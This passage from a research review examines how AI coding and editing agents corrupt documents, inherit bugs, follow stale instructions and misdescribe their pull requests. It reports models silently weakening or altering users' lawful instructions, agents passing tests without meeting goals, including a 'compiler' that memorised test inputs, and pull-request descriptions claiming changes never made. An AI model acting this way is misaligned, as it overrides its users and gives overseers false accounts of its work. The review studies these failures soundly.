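In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out every changed file in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models in a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python. All four did worse with the harness, by about six points on average after ten round trips. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with the harness and 71.5% without it, and the whole gap was already present after the first round trip.

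The result is surprising because the harness made the distractors easier to avoid. It listed the files by name and let the model choose which to open, and GPT 5.4 opened only 16% of the distractors.

In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the software developer Simon Willison objected that reading a whole file and writing it back is just another form of round-tripping. The harness had no command for replacing or inserting a piece of text, which Willison considered essential for avoiding risky rewrites. Another commenter called the paper irrelevant, arguing that all coding agents make targeted edits.

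Willison's criticism is fair as far as the tool experiment goes. GPT 5.4 could have written replacement commands in Python, but in about half of its tasks it wrote files directly without running any code. Laban told VentureBeat that models can't yet write reliable programs on the fly for so many file formats, and that they fall back on rewriting whole files when they fail. He proposed narrower tools, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

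Two later studies support the idea that retyping text is a weak point. One of them, *PatchWrite* (2026), tested an editing system for AI-drafted manuscripts and reports a preservation score for the surrounding text of 1.00 with one-line patches and 0.00 with rewrites of whole sections. In that comparison, a script stood in for the model and supplied the edits. Small patches can still be wrong. When a real model wrote them, using the final version of the prompt, only 85% of those the system accepted passed a strict check that they had fixed the intended fault.

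*When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compared agents with direct model calls on the task of matching classical texts to their translations. Of 452 direct outputs, 15 were invalid, mostly because of small copying errors, such as closing a quotation mark or skipping a repeated phrase. Every agent output was valid. The agents had found their own way to avoid these errors, which suggests that the poor result for tools in DELEGATE-52 does not apply to all agents.

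Rewriting a whole file can also destroy someone else's work. *RevGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a paper to change its title. Before the agent saves the change, a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent then writes back its older copy with the new title, which erases the co-author's revision. The paper still compiles and has its new title, so there is no sign of a failure.

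However, small, targeted edits would not suit every task in DELEGATE-52. For example, splitting a ledger by category requires the model to classify and move every entry. The benchmark excludes jobs that a short program could do alone, and its edits are designed to be harder than correcting a line.

After the paper drew attention, Microsoft published a clarification titled *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It calls the benchmark a stress test and warns against treating the simple harness as representative of production systems. It also says the study did not measure whether the models completed their tasks or users were satisfied. It gives a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the results of the five best models in the study, and a loss of less than 1% for Python.

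Microsoft also says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the note includes no measurements to support it. The 25% loss is best read as an estimate for a model that makes large changes with little checking, not as a forecast for all agents.

### Newer models and production harnesses

Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since April 2026, but those models would probably score higher. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7% after ten round trips, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon reach the top of the benchmark if that trend continued.

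Newer models are considerably better at single edits. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) tests changes to programs that describe three-dimensional objects. GPT-5.4 averaged 40.1 across six groups of tasks, while GPT-6 Astra reached 67.6. Claude Opus improved even more, from 34.3 for version 4.6 to 67.6 for version 5.5. But performance on single edits can't establish how a document will look after twenty, as the different results of GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 in DELEGATE-52 show.

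Tests of production harnesses have mostly used separate jobs instead of long chains of edits. *WordInferBench* (2026), for example, runs Claude Code, Codex and Kimi CLI on Word documents and separately checks whether they left the rest of the document unchanged. *DocOps* (2026) found that model-harness combinations did substantially worse on tasks that required tracking more steps and preserving a document's structure. *LEDGER* (2026) comes closer to ordinary revision, with sequences of three to five edits, each depending on the earlier ones. DELEGATE-52 has no such dependence, because its round trips have to work in any order.

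Stronger models can also make deliberate, undisclosed changes to a document. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms or updating an internal API. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, compared with 6% for the other 13 models combined. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude changes, about three-quarters of the replies included an admission that the model had substituted its own judgement.

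The study examined only single drafts, so it does not show whether such changes accumulate. Unlike copying errors, the changes were apparently deliberate. But a later session cannot detect from the draft that it departs from what the user asked for, and more accurate copying would not prevent this problem.

### README files and written conclusions

The near-perfect results for Python don't carry over to a project's documentation. In DELEGATE-52, models did better on repetitive and heavily structured documents than on natural prose. A README may include commands and tables, but its claims about what a program does and how well it works are mostly in prose, and written conclusions are nearly all prose.

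This comparison has limits. The effect of prose was fairly small, and the analysis used only GPT 5.2 after single round trips. Structured records averaged 91.5%, lower than the 94.4% for creative and media files, so structure alone doesn't protect a document. The scores also depend on 52 different parsers, which may not be equally strict.

The type of edit probably matters as much as the type of document. GPT 5.2 did worse at splitting, merging and classifying content than at making local changes to text. An agent that uses a replacement command to update one version number in a README risks little damage to the rest of the file, but reorganising or summarising the README is much closer to the DELEGATE-52 tasks. Local edits also leave in place any stale statement that the agent overlooks.

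In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people had written in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. The models' revisions also moved the essays in a common direction, whereas human revisions were smaller and more varied. This second finding relies on sentence embeddings, which represent text as numbers so that a program can measure similarity. Laban and colleagues found that embeddings agreed only moderately with their parsers, so the direction of the shift is more informative than its exact size.

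*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly used chains of translations and found that small changes in wording, meaning and factual detail could accumulate, so that the text drifted away from the source. The failures in DELEGATE-52 were sudden and large. The difference may be that a translation changes every sentence, while a ledger edit mostly moves entries around. A conclusion that an agent rephrases in every session could suffer both gradual drift and sudden large failures.

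*Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed content through 100 rewrites by AI models and then asked people to read either the original or the final version. Readers found the rewritten text more polished and more credible, but it gave them poorer factual information. Maintainers therefore can't judge from how well a conclusion is written whether the agent has kept the original numbers and qualifications. Comparing the conclusion with the original results is safer than comparing it with the previous draft.

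## Experiments on agents that build on earlier code and stale instructions

Two studies from 2026 test whether damage from one code edit makes the next edit more likely to fail, by comparing the same edit on a clean copy and a damaged one. DELEGATE-52 can't show this because no model in it made the same edit on both. Other experiments give agents an outdated instruction or memory and record whether they act on it.

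An earlier task can leave behind several kinds of problems. Messy code works but is hard to change. Broken code does the wrong thing, whether or not a test catches it. False text, such as an outdated line in an instruction file, can mislead an agent even if all the code is correct. So far, the evidence that these problems harm later tasks is clearest for broken code and weakest for messy code.

### The same change on human code and on agent code

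In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed a method called CodeThread. It starts from an ordinary benchmark task, which consists of a repository, an issue (a written bug report or feature request) and tests that a correct solution must pass. The researchers deleted the contents of certain functions and had an agent rewrite them from a description, giving them two versions of the repository, one with the developers' functions and one with the agent's.

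They kept a pair only if the agent's version passed all the tests of existing behaviour and still failed the tests for the issue. In those cases, the agent had restored the old behaviour without already resolving the issue. The same agent then tried to resolve the issue on each version.

The table shows the percentage of issues resolved, first on human code and then on agent code, for tasks that all four models had in common.

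| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench | 16 | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |

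Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, equally well in one and better in three. Some of these differences mean very little. Every change on SWE-Bench Multilingual comes from a single task, as does Claude's gain on FeatBench, and GPT-5's 12.5-point loss on FeatBench comes from two. SWE-Bench Pro has the most tasks, so its results are the most informative. Three models lost between 7 and 13 points on it, while GPT-5 gained slightly.

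Counting tasks that only some of the models shared, the attempts on human code and agent code had different outcomes in 454 cases. The attempt on human code was the one that succeeded in 64% of them. Overall, the success rate was about five percentage points lower on agent code. Each attempt ran only once, so many of the 454 differences are probably due to chance, but chance alone should have split them about evenly.

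Patel and colleagues found that changes to input checks or error handling predicted which attempt would fail, while standard measures of messiness in the first change, such as its length and the number of paths through its functions, did not. If the agent's first version had altered these checks or error handling, the odds that only the attempt built on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent might return a default value for a missing attribute where the original code raised an error. The existing tests did not catch such changes, so the problem is closer to broken code than to messy code. All the predictors together explained only a small part of the variation.

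The researchers also checked whether differences between the agent's first change and the developers' remained after the second change. They took 262 cases in which only the attempt built on human code had succeeded and the agent's first version differed from the developers' in more than style. A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, judged that the difference remained unchanged in 85.9% of these cases and that the agent rewrote or corrected it in 6.9%.

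However, the judge traced the failing test to the surviving divergence in only 20.6% of cases and found the failure unrelated in 74.4%. The 20.6% figure is uncertain because the human audit of the judge checked how it labeled divergences but not how it traced failures. Still, the results suggest that an agent rarely cleans up such differences by accident, and that most of the loss has some other cause.

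### Inherited test failures

CodeThread discards any first change that fails the existing tests. Because real projects don't do this, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, leave agents' faulty changes in the code. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three successive changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from its own. Each task begins in a new session, so only the repository carries over.

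The study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first two result columns in the table show how often the final code passed both the new task's tests and all earlier ones. The last column shows the percentage-point difference for the new task's tests alone.

| State of the agent's own starting code | Cases | From developers' code (%) | From agent's own code (%) | Difference on new task alone |
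| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 | −5.6 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3 | 57.0 | −1.1 |

Agents solved fewer new tasks when they built on their own code in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so noise probably doesn't explain the later losses. The average loss grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third, which is some evidence that losses accumulate, though the sequence was very short.

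About two-thirds of the agents' starting repositories already failed an earlier test. In 28% of these failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the work was missing. In 26%, the tests required names or function signatures that the agent's code lacked, perhaps only because the agent had chosen different names from the developers. In 38%, the code ran but behaved incorrectly. When Pan and colleagues looked only at this last group, the share of new tasks that agents solved was still 4.4 percentage points lower when they started from their own code.

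In one case, from the python_unidiff project, an agent repeated its own bug in later code. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function for reading a patch from a string. Its function lost the line endings when it split the string into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make a related constructor accept strings. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it read its earlier line-splitting logic, reused it in the constructor and failed in the same way.

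#### Does the disadvantage disappear when earlier tests pass?

On the study's main measure, agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code than from the developers' code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). This comparison covers cases where the agent's code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the next task. Pan and colleagues conclude that such code is as good a starting point as the developers' code.

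That conclusion is a little too strong. For the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of a few points is possible. These cases were also easier, since agents that started from the developers' code passed all the tests in 54% of them, compared with 24% of the cases with inherited failures.

CodeThread's results suggest the opposite, since agents still lost about five points even though all of the agent-written versions passed the existing tests. Several differences between the studies could explain this. CodeThread tested older models and included large professional projects, whereas the median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python. CodeThread's agents also rewrote existing functions, so they had more opportunity to change behaviour that other code relied on but no test covered.

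In another example, from SWE-Maintain, an agent had to make a scheduling library, parse_crontab, work under Python 3. The developer had defined a replacement for the missing function `xrange` for the whole module, while the agent changed only the calls that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code in the project used the name the developer had defined. That name did not exist in the agent's version, so 8 of 10 tests then failed.

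The developers had an advantage because they wrote the later code to fit their own earlier choices. Any comparison that uses a project's real history has some of this bias. Still, the two studies together suggest that keeping earlier tests passing removes most of the disadvantage of agent-written code, though probably not quite all of it in large projects.

#### How often agents repaired what they inherited

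Only 1.9% of the cases that started with a failing test ended with every test passing. This understates how often agents repaired the inherited failure, because they also had to solve the new task for every test to pass. When agents started the same cases from the developers' code, every test passed in 23.7% of them. Dividing 1.9 by 23.7 suggests that agents repaired inherited failures perhaps 8% of the time.

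The tests for earlier tasks were hidden, so agents had no direct sign that anything was broken. The low rate therefore doesn't show that they ignored known bugs. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping those tests in the project and running them after every change, which would give agents the information they lacked in the experiment.

When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens when starting from their own code. Inherited failures therefore reduced how often agents succeeded but barely affected how many tokens they used when they did.

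### Messy code and the limits of tests

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how a program's structure changes as an agent keeps extending it. The agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program to a first specification and then adds features over several checkpoints. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then more complex search patterns, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rework it later.

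The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, and the study tested 15 models. It used two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its line count, and erosion is the share of the program's total weight in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with complexity 16 and eight 25-line functions with complexity 4. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones weigh 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds its next feature to the large function and it grows to 144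 lines and complexity 20, erosion rises to 60%.

Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts, but they were built to different specifications, so the kind of program may explain part of the gap.

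Prompts that asked for cleaner code made agents' initial code cleaner, but quality then declined as fast as it did without them. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12% and slightly reduced correctness. Maintainers can't rely on such prompts to preserve code quality as a project grows.

It is less clear that messy code itself causes later failures. The share of core tests passed fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, but the later checkpoints may be harder, and the benchmark doesn't run them on cleaner code for comparison. In SWE-Maintain, no structural property of an agent's earlier change predicted that it would hinder the next task, although simpler changes were associated with a few extra successes. Patel and colleagues also found no effect of messiness in the first change. But both studies cover only one or two earlier changes, and poor structure might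 matter more after dozens.

GPT 5.5, the best model Orlanski and colleagues tested, passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but at only 14.8% when the tests from earlier checkpoints also had to pass. At nearly half of the checkpoints where it passed the new tests, the program therefore failed to meet an older requirement.

Passing visible tests also becomes weaker evidence that a program works as programs grow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests that checked features one at a time, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates varied widely, but its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage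 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, meaning that the agent has passed the tests without meeting the user's goal. The name fits some cases, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but others look more like ordinary failures to make features work together. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide. SWE-Maintain's favourable result depends on tests that cover the behaviour later tasks need, and the tests available in a large project may not cover it.

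### Requirements that arrive one at a time

In most of these experiments, each task comes with a complete description. In research projects, a user often explains one design choice now and another several requests later. *When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies how well agents' code follows the intended design in this setting. Its benchmark uses 20 machine-learning papers, broken down into 371 components that an evaluator can look for in the finished code. Faithfulness loss is how much less closely the code matches the intended design when the agent learns the design gradually than when it has the full specification from the start.

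A faithfulness loss can arise without messy code or a false document. An agent might implement an early design choice correctly, lose track of it as the conversation grows, and write a later component that assumes something else. Each piece could still pass its own test. To address this, Yan and colleagues propose ProjectGuard, which keeps a record of the project's state outside the conversation, where the agent can consult it later.

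*StateHarness* (2026) describes a similar system in more detail. The system has four persistent records, including one that holds the current subproblem and the agent's working hypothesis, and another that lists connections between code, tests, documentation and configuration. When the hypothesis changes, the agent replaces the current entry and saves the old reasoning and the reason for the change in an event log. The harness then uses fixed rules to produce a short briefing from the records.

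The list of connections could help with desynchronisation, since Git keeps no such list. But the agent has to write these records and keep them up to date, and it would read any wrong entry at every step, much like an outdated instruction file.

### Stale commands, locations and procedures

The most detailed test of false text is the November 2026 experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, which includes the pyflow test command described earlier. They studied three real instructions that had become wrong when code moved:

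- In pyflow, a command for running one group of tests named a folder that no longer existed.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the instruction files gave the old location of the code that defines the predictor interface.
- In aghub, a project written in Rust, a procedure for adding a new component sent the reader to an old folder.

All three lines had remained through later edits to their files, including 13 edits in cog's case. The researchers prepared three versions of each instruction file, with the line left stale, corrected or removed. They then planted 22 bugs in the code and had Claude Code fix each one several times under every version. There were 732 runs across two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The code and the bug report were the same in all three conditions, so any differences in the results should come from the instruction.

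The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

| Instruction | Stale line | Corrected line | Line removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

#### When agents followed the stale line

Agents used a stale line when their task led them to it. Every pyflow fix ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent ran the documented command. In cog, the bugs were close to the outdated location, but no task needed that file and no agent looked for it.

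The aghub results depended on how specific the bug report was. When the report only said that some component descriptions were behaving wrongly, Haiku used the old folder in all 20 runs and Sonnet in 19 of 20. When the report named the faulty function and its current module, Haiku used the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and usually searched for the function by name instead. Sonnet still looked in the old folder in 12 of 20 runs, so correct information in the task did not always override the file.

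Agents used a stale path from the instruction file in 133 runs but mentioned the file beforehand in only two of them. Someone reading the action log would see an agent look in the wrong folder but would probably not learn why.

#### What it cost

The agents fixed the bugs almost every time, whichever version of the file they had. Stale instructions measurably added work in only one case. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls with the stale test command, compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. This difference came from an exploratory analysis and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to tell whether the stale command added work.

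Deleting the stale command did not help Sonnet, which again needed 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, agents in 20 runs still guessed the old folder from the structure of the code after the deletion. Correcting the line eliminated both problems.

More worryingly, the failure often looked like a success. In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale command, at least one test call ran no tests, and Claude Code did not mark any of those calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, this happened the first time the agent checked its fix. Sonnet always went on to run real tests. Haiku did so in 36 of the 38 runs where it used the stale path, and the other two ended without it running any real tests.

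An agent that stopped after the empty test run could have made an unsupported claim, as in the earlier pyflow example. Agents usually noticed the problem in time, at least when bugs were small and there was no pressure to finish early.

#### Why the line stayed in the file

After using a stale path, agents found a working one in 130 of 133 runs, typically within two more calls. They mentioned the mismatch in the final message in 21 runs. Sonnet produced 17 of these, all on pyflow tasks where the bug report named the faulty function. In those tasks, it usually ran into the stale command while checking its fix. When it ran into the same command earlier, while reproducing the bug, it never mentioned the mismatch in its final message.

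No agent suggested correcting the line or changed an instruction file. In its final reports, Haiku sometimes pointed out other outdated passages in aghub's file, often adding that it had left them alone because they were not part of the bug.

This is reasonable behaviour for an agent with a narrow assignment, and Mehtiyev and colleagues make clear that they did not ask for documentation work. Many maintenance tasks are equally narrow, though. In the accumulation formula, the repair rate for these lines was zero, so the same obstacle would hinder each new session slightly until a person or a differently instructed agent corrected the file.

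### Stale coding conventions

A missing folder eventually produces an error, which gives the agent a reason to look elsewhere, but an outdated coding convention may produce no error. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` instead of a logging system. They then had Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, add a feature, in 160 runs with only the stale instruction file and 160 with an added instruction.

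With the stale file alone, the agents followed it in 90.1% of their choices and followed the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex also changed working code to fit the stale convention, and in 17 of those the project's original tests no longer passed.

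Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The harness presents the instruction file as instructions, but code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text in a file or web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, even a stale line in the instruction file has more authority than the code.

The added instruction supports this explanation. This one sentence gave existing code precedence when code and documentation disagree, and it raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91.4%. But in every project the file was the outdated source. If a team had documented a new convention before changing the old code, the same sentence could make an agent continue the practice the team wanted to abandon.

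A wrong convention can also be worse than none. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues. Agents in that experiment chose the better implementation in every scored decision when a written standard recommended it, in 33% when there was no standard, and in none when the standard recommended the worse practice. Deleting a stale convention may therefore help considerably, even if nobody has time to write a correct replacement. Deleting the stale pyflow test command, by contrast, saved Sonnet no work.

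### How instruction files grow

Lines stay in instruction files for a long time. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The average file grew 226% in length. Outside large rewrites, each commit added a net 4.7 instructions.

Maintainers rarely removed instructions one by one. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in a commit that cut at least three-quarters of the file. The files then grew faster than before. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite, the median growth rate rose from 2.8% to 4.8% per commit.

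People were less likely to delete older instructions, though one might expect the opposite if requirements just expired with time. Chakrabarti argues that people forget why they added a line and then hesitate to remove it because they can't tell what might break. The paper extrapolates from the decline in deletion rate with age to estimate that about three-quarters of instructions would never be deleted individually.

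A mixture of fragile and sturdy instructions can also make the deletion rate fall, just as a mixture can make the hazard fall in the half-life model. Chakrabarti tested one common version of this explanation and found it fitted the data poorly, but other kinds of mixture remain possible.

An artificial experiment supports the role of forgotten reasons more directly. A model repeatedly revised a set of instructions to satisfy requirements that it couldn't see. After 51 rounds, the instructions were 211% larger than the reference set when the model could not leave comments, and 1.4% larger when it could record why it had added each line. Both versions met 44% of the requirements. In the real repositories, only 0.9% of instructions included a reason.

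Growth doesn't necessarily make a file stale, since a long file can be entirely correct. Many files don't grow at all. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that people had changed only 59% to 67% of instruction files in more than one commit. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which most `.cursorrules` files, the equivalent for the Cursor code editor, never changed after their creation. Xu and Wu cite a survey in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories had only their original commit.

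These findings are compatible, because Chakrabarti could measure growth only in files that people kept editing. A file that nobody edits can become outdated as the code changes, and a file that people only add to can keep outdated lines next to the new ones. A checker flagged instruction files in 23.0% of 356 public repositories for referring to code that no longer existed, though a flagged reference is only a potential error.

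### Outdated memories

A new observation can make an old note outdated without directly contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect this, using scenarios about a personal assistant's memory of its user. In one, the user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes for the time being, even though the user never said they would stop cycling.

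The researchers asked three questions for each of 400 scenarios. In one, they asked directly whether the old fact still held. In another, they assumed it did, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan for the daily ride. In the third, they asked for help with something that depended on the new situation, such as a commuting plan, without mentioning either fact.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% of answers correct overall, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.4. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as the user's home city, Gemini answered the direct question correctly 92% of the time, but rejected a false assumption only 30% of the time and applied the new fact without prompting 71% of the time. When the change affected the old fact indirectly, as with the broken leg, the three figures fell to 69%, 14% and 55%.

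These results come from conversations, not repositories, and newer models may do much better. However, the indirect cases resemble documentation drift. In the weather-converter example, the second session added a validation step without mentioning speed, so an agent had to infer that the benchmark figure might no longer hold. The low scores for rejecting false assumptions also suggest that an agent might comply with a request like "explain in the summary why the program is nearly twice as fast", which assumes the stale claim is true, even if the agent could have spotted the error when asked directly.

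LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the study, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered many of them wrongly, so finding the newer information wasn't the main difficulty. When it saved new information, the outdated entry was among its closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Both the old and new versions then stayed in memory.

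Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks whether each related memory is still valid when it saves new information. With GPT-4o mini, the prototype raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. It rejected false assumptions in about three-quarters of cases, but applied the new facts without prompting only 32% of the time after direct changes and 43% after indirect ones. Marking an old memory as stale was much more reliable at stopping the model from repeating it than at getting the model to use the replacement.

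## Observation of agents at work: pull requests and session logs

In the experiments above, researchers chose the tasks and often planted the errors, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents leave documents out of date in ordinary projects. Public records of real work provide some evidence. A pull request shows which files an agent changed and how it described the change, and a session log shows what the agent did before it wrote its report. Five observational studies from 2026 rely on three collections of these records. AIDev contains pull requests by five coding agents, while SWE-chat and SpecStory contain session logs that developers made public. Studies that use the same collection are subject to the same biases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between studies that use different collections.

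### Code changes without documentation

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (October 2026, *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*) checked whether agents update documentation when they change code, using 29,669 pull requests from 2,585 repositories in AIDev.

A program classified each changed file by its name and location. Markdown files, text files and everything in a `docs` folder counted as documentation. Source, configuration and build files counted as code. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn labelled a pull request as drifted if it changed at least one code file and no documentation file.

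By this measure, 63.2% of the pull requests had drifted, with rates from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for Devin. Agents updated documentation in 44.8% of merged pull requests that added a feature, but in only 23.2% of those that fixed a bug and 22.5% of those that restructured code.

The 63.2% figure is a proxy for false documentation, because it counts missing edits. If an agent renames an internal variable, the pull request counts as drifted even though no document needs to change. Conversely, if the session that added validation in the weather-converter example also added a line to a changelog, its pull request would count as documented, even though the README's speed figure had just become outdated. The program also missed comments inside code files and documentation kept on separate websites.

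There is also no human baseline, because AIDev has no file-level data for human pull requests. People might do better, worse or about the same. Codex wrote 65.8% of the pull requests, but excluding them gives a similar rate (65.3%). The data end on 4 August 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then.

### How pull-request size reversed the result

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also looked at whether missing documentation predicts later bug fixes. At first it seemed to predict fewer. Among the 19,881 merged pull requests, those without documentation were followed by an average of 2.11 fixes to the same files within 30 days, compared with 3.78 for those with documentation.

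This happened because pull requests with documentation were larger. They changed 16.3 code files on average, compared with 4.2 for the others, so about four times as many files could receive a later fix. Comparing individual code files removes this difference in size and reverses the result. The table shows the share of changed code files that later received at least one fix.

| How the file was changed | Fixed within 30 days | Fixed within 60 days | Fixed within 90 days |
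| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With documentation | 14.1% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Without documentation | 15.3% | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| Relative difference | +8.6% | +11.3% | +11.7% |

Both results can be true because pull requests with documentation contained more code files. Each of those files was slightly less likely to need fixing, but there were more of them to fix. At the 30-day rates, the average pull request with documentation contained about 2.3 code files that later received a fix (16.3 × 14.1%), compared with about 0.6 in the average one without (4.2 × 15.3%).

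The remaining difference is only 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and it may have little to do with documentation, because the comparison does not account for the type of task. Agents rarely update documentation when they fix bugs, and a file that has just needed one fix may well need another. Some later fixes must also be for older, unrelated bugs. The difference is therefore weak evidence that missing documentation leads to defects.

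More than half of the pull requests in both groups merged within five minutes, mostly through automation. The median time to merge was 40 seconds with documentation and 184 seconds without. At that speed, a person has little chance to notice an outdated README before the merge.

### Whether documentation follows later

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn then tracked each code file for 90 days to see whether a later pull request changed it together with some documentation. This happened for 48.2% of the files that agents had first changed with documentation and 24.0% of those they had first changed without it. Some projects document more than others, which explains part of the gap. Within the 487 repositories where agents had changed some files with documentation and others without it, the estimated difference was 18.9 percentage points, with a wide interval from 3.0 to 34.8.

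The paper concludes that drift compounds, but its data better support the narrower claim that drift persists. The 24% is not the kind of repair rate used in the accumulation formula, because the later documentation edit might describe different code and the first change might not have needed documentation. Files that no later pull request touched also seem to count as undocumented, and the data would probably miss README corrections made by hand. Pull requests from the summer of 2025 had less than 90 days of follow-up, which lowers both percentages.

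### Descriptions that do not match the code

The text of a pull request can be wrong as well. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests, also from AIDev. They gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

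The scope part measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned, such as tests. The last part compares the wording with the type of task. Gong and colleagues classed a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406, or 1.7%. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and below 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

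This rate is probably too low. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the score identified only 55% of the clear mismatches among them, with a precision of 74%. They picked the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, so the sample can't show how many mismatches the score missed among the thousands of pull requests with good scores. The score also doesn't account for what the sentences mean, so a description that mentions the right files but falsely claims that the program is now twice as fast could score 1.

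Gong and colleagues sorted 432 pull requests with partly or clearly mismatched descriptions into eight types. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes the agent had not made, which they call phantom changes. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had generic or unfinished text. The other five types made up the remaining 14%.

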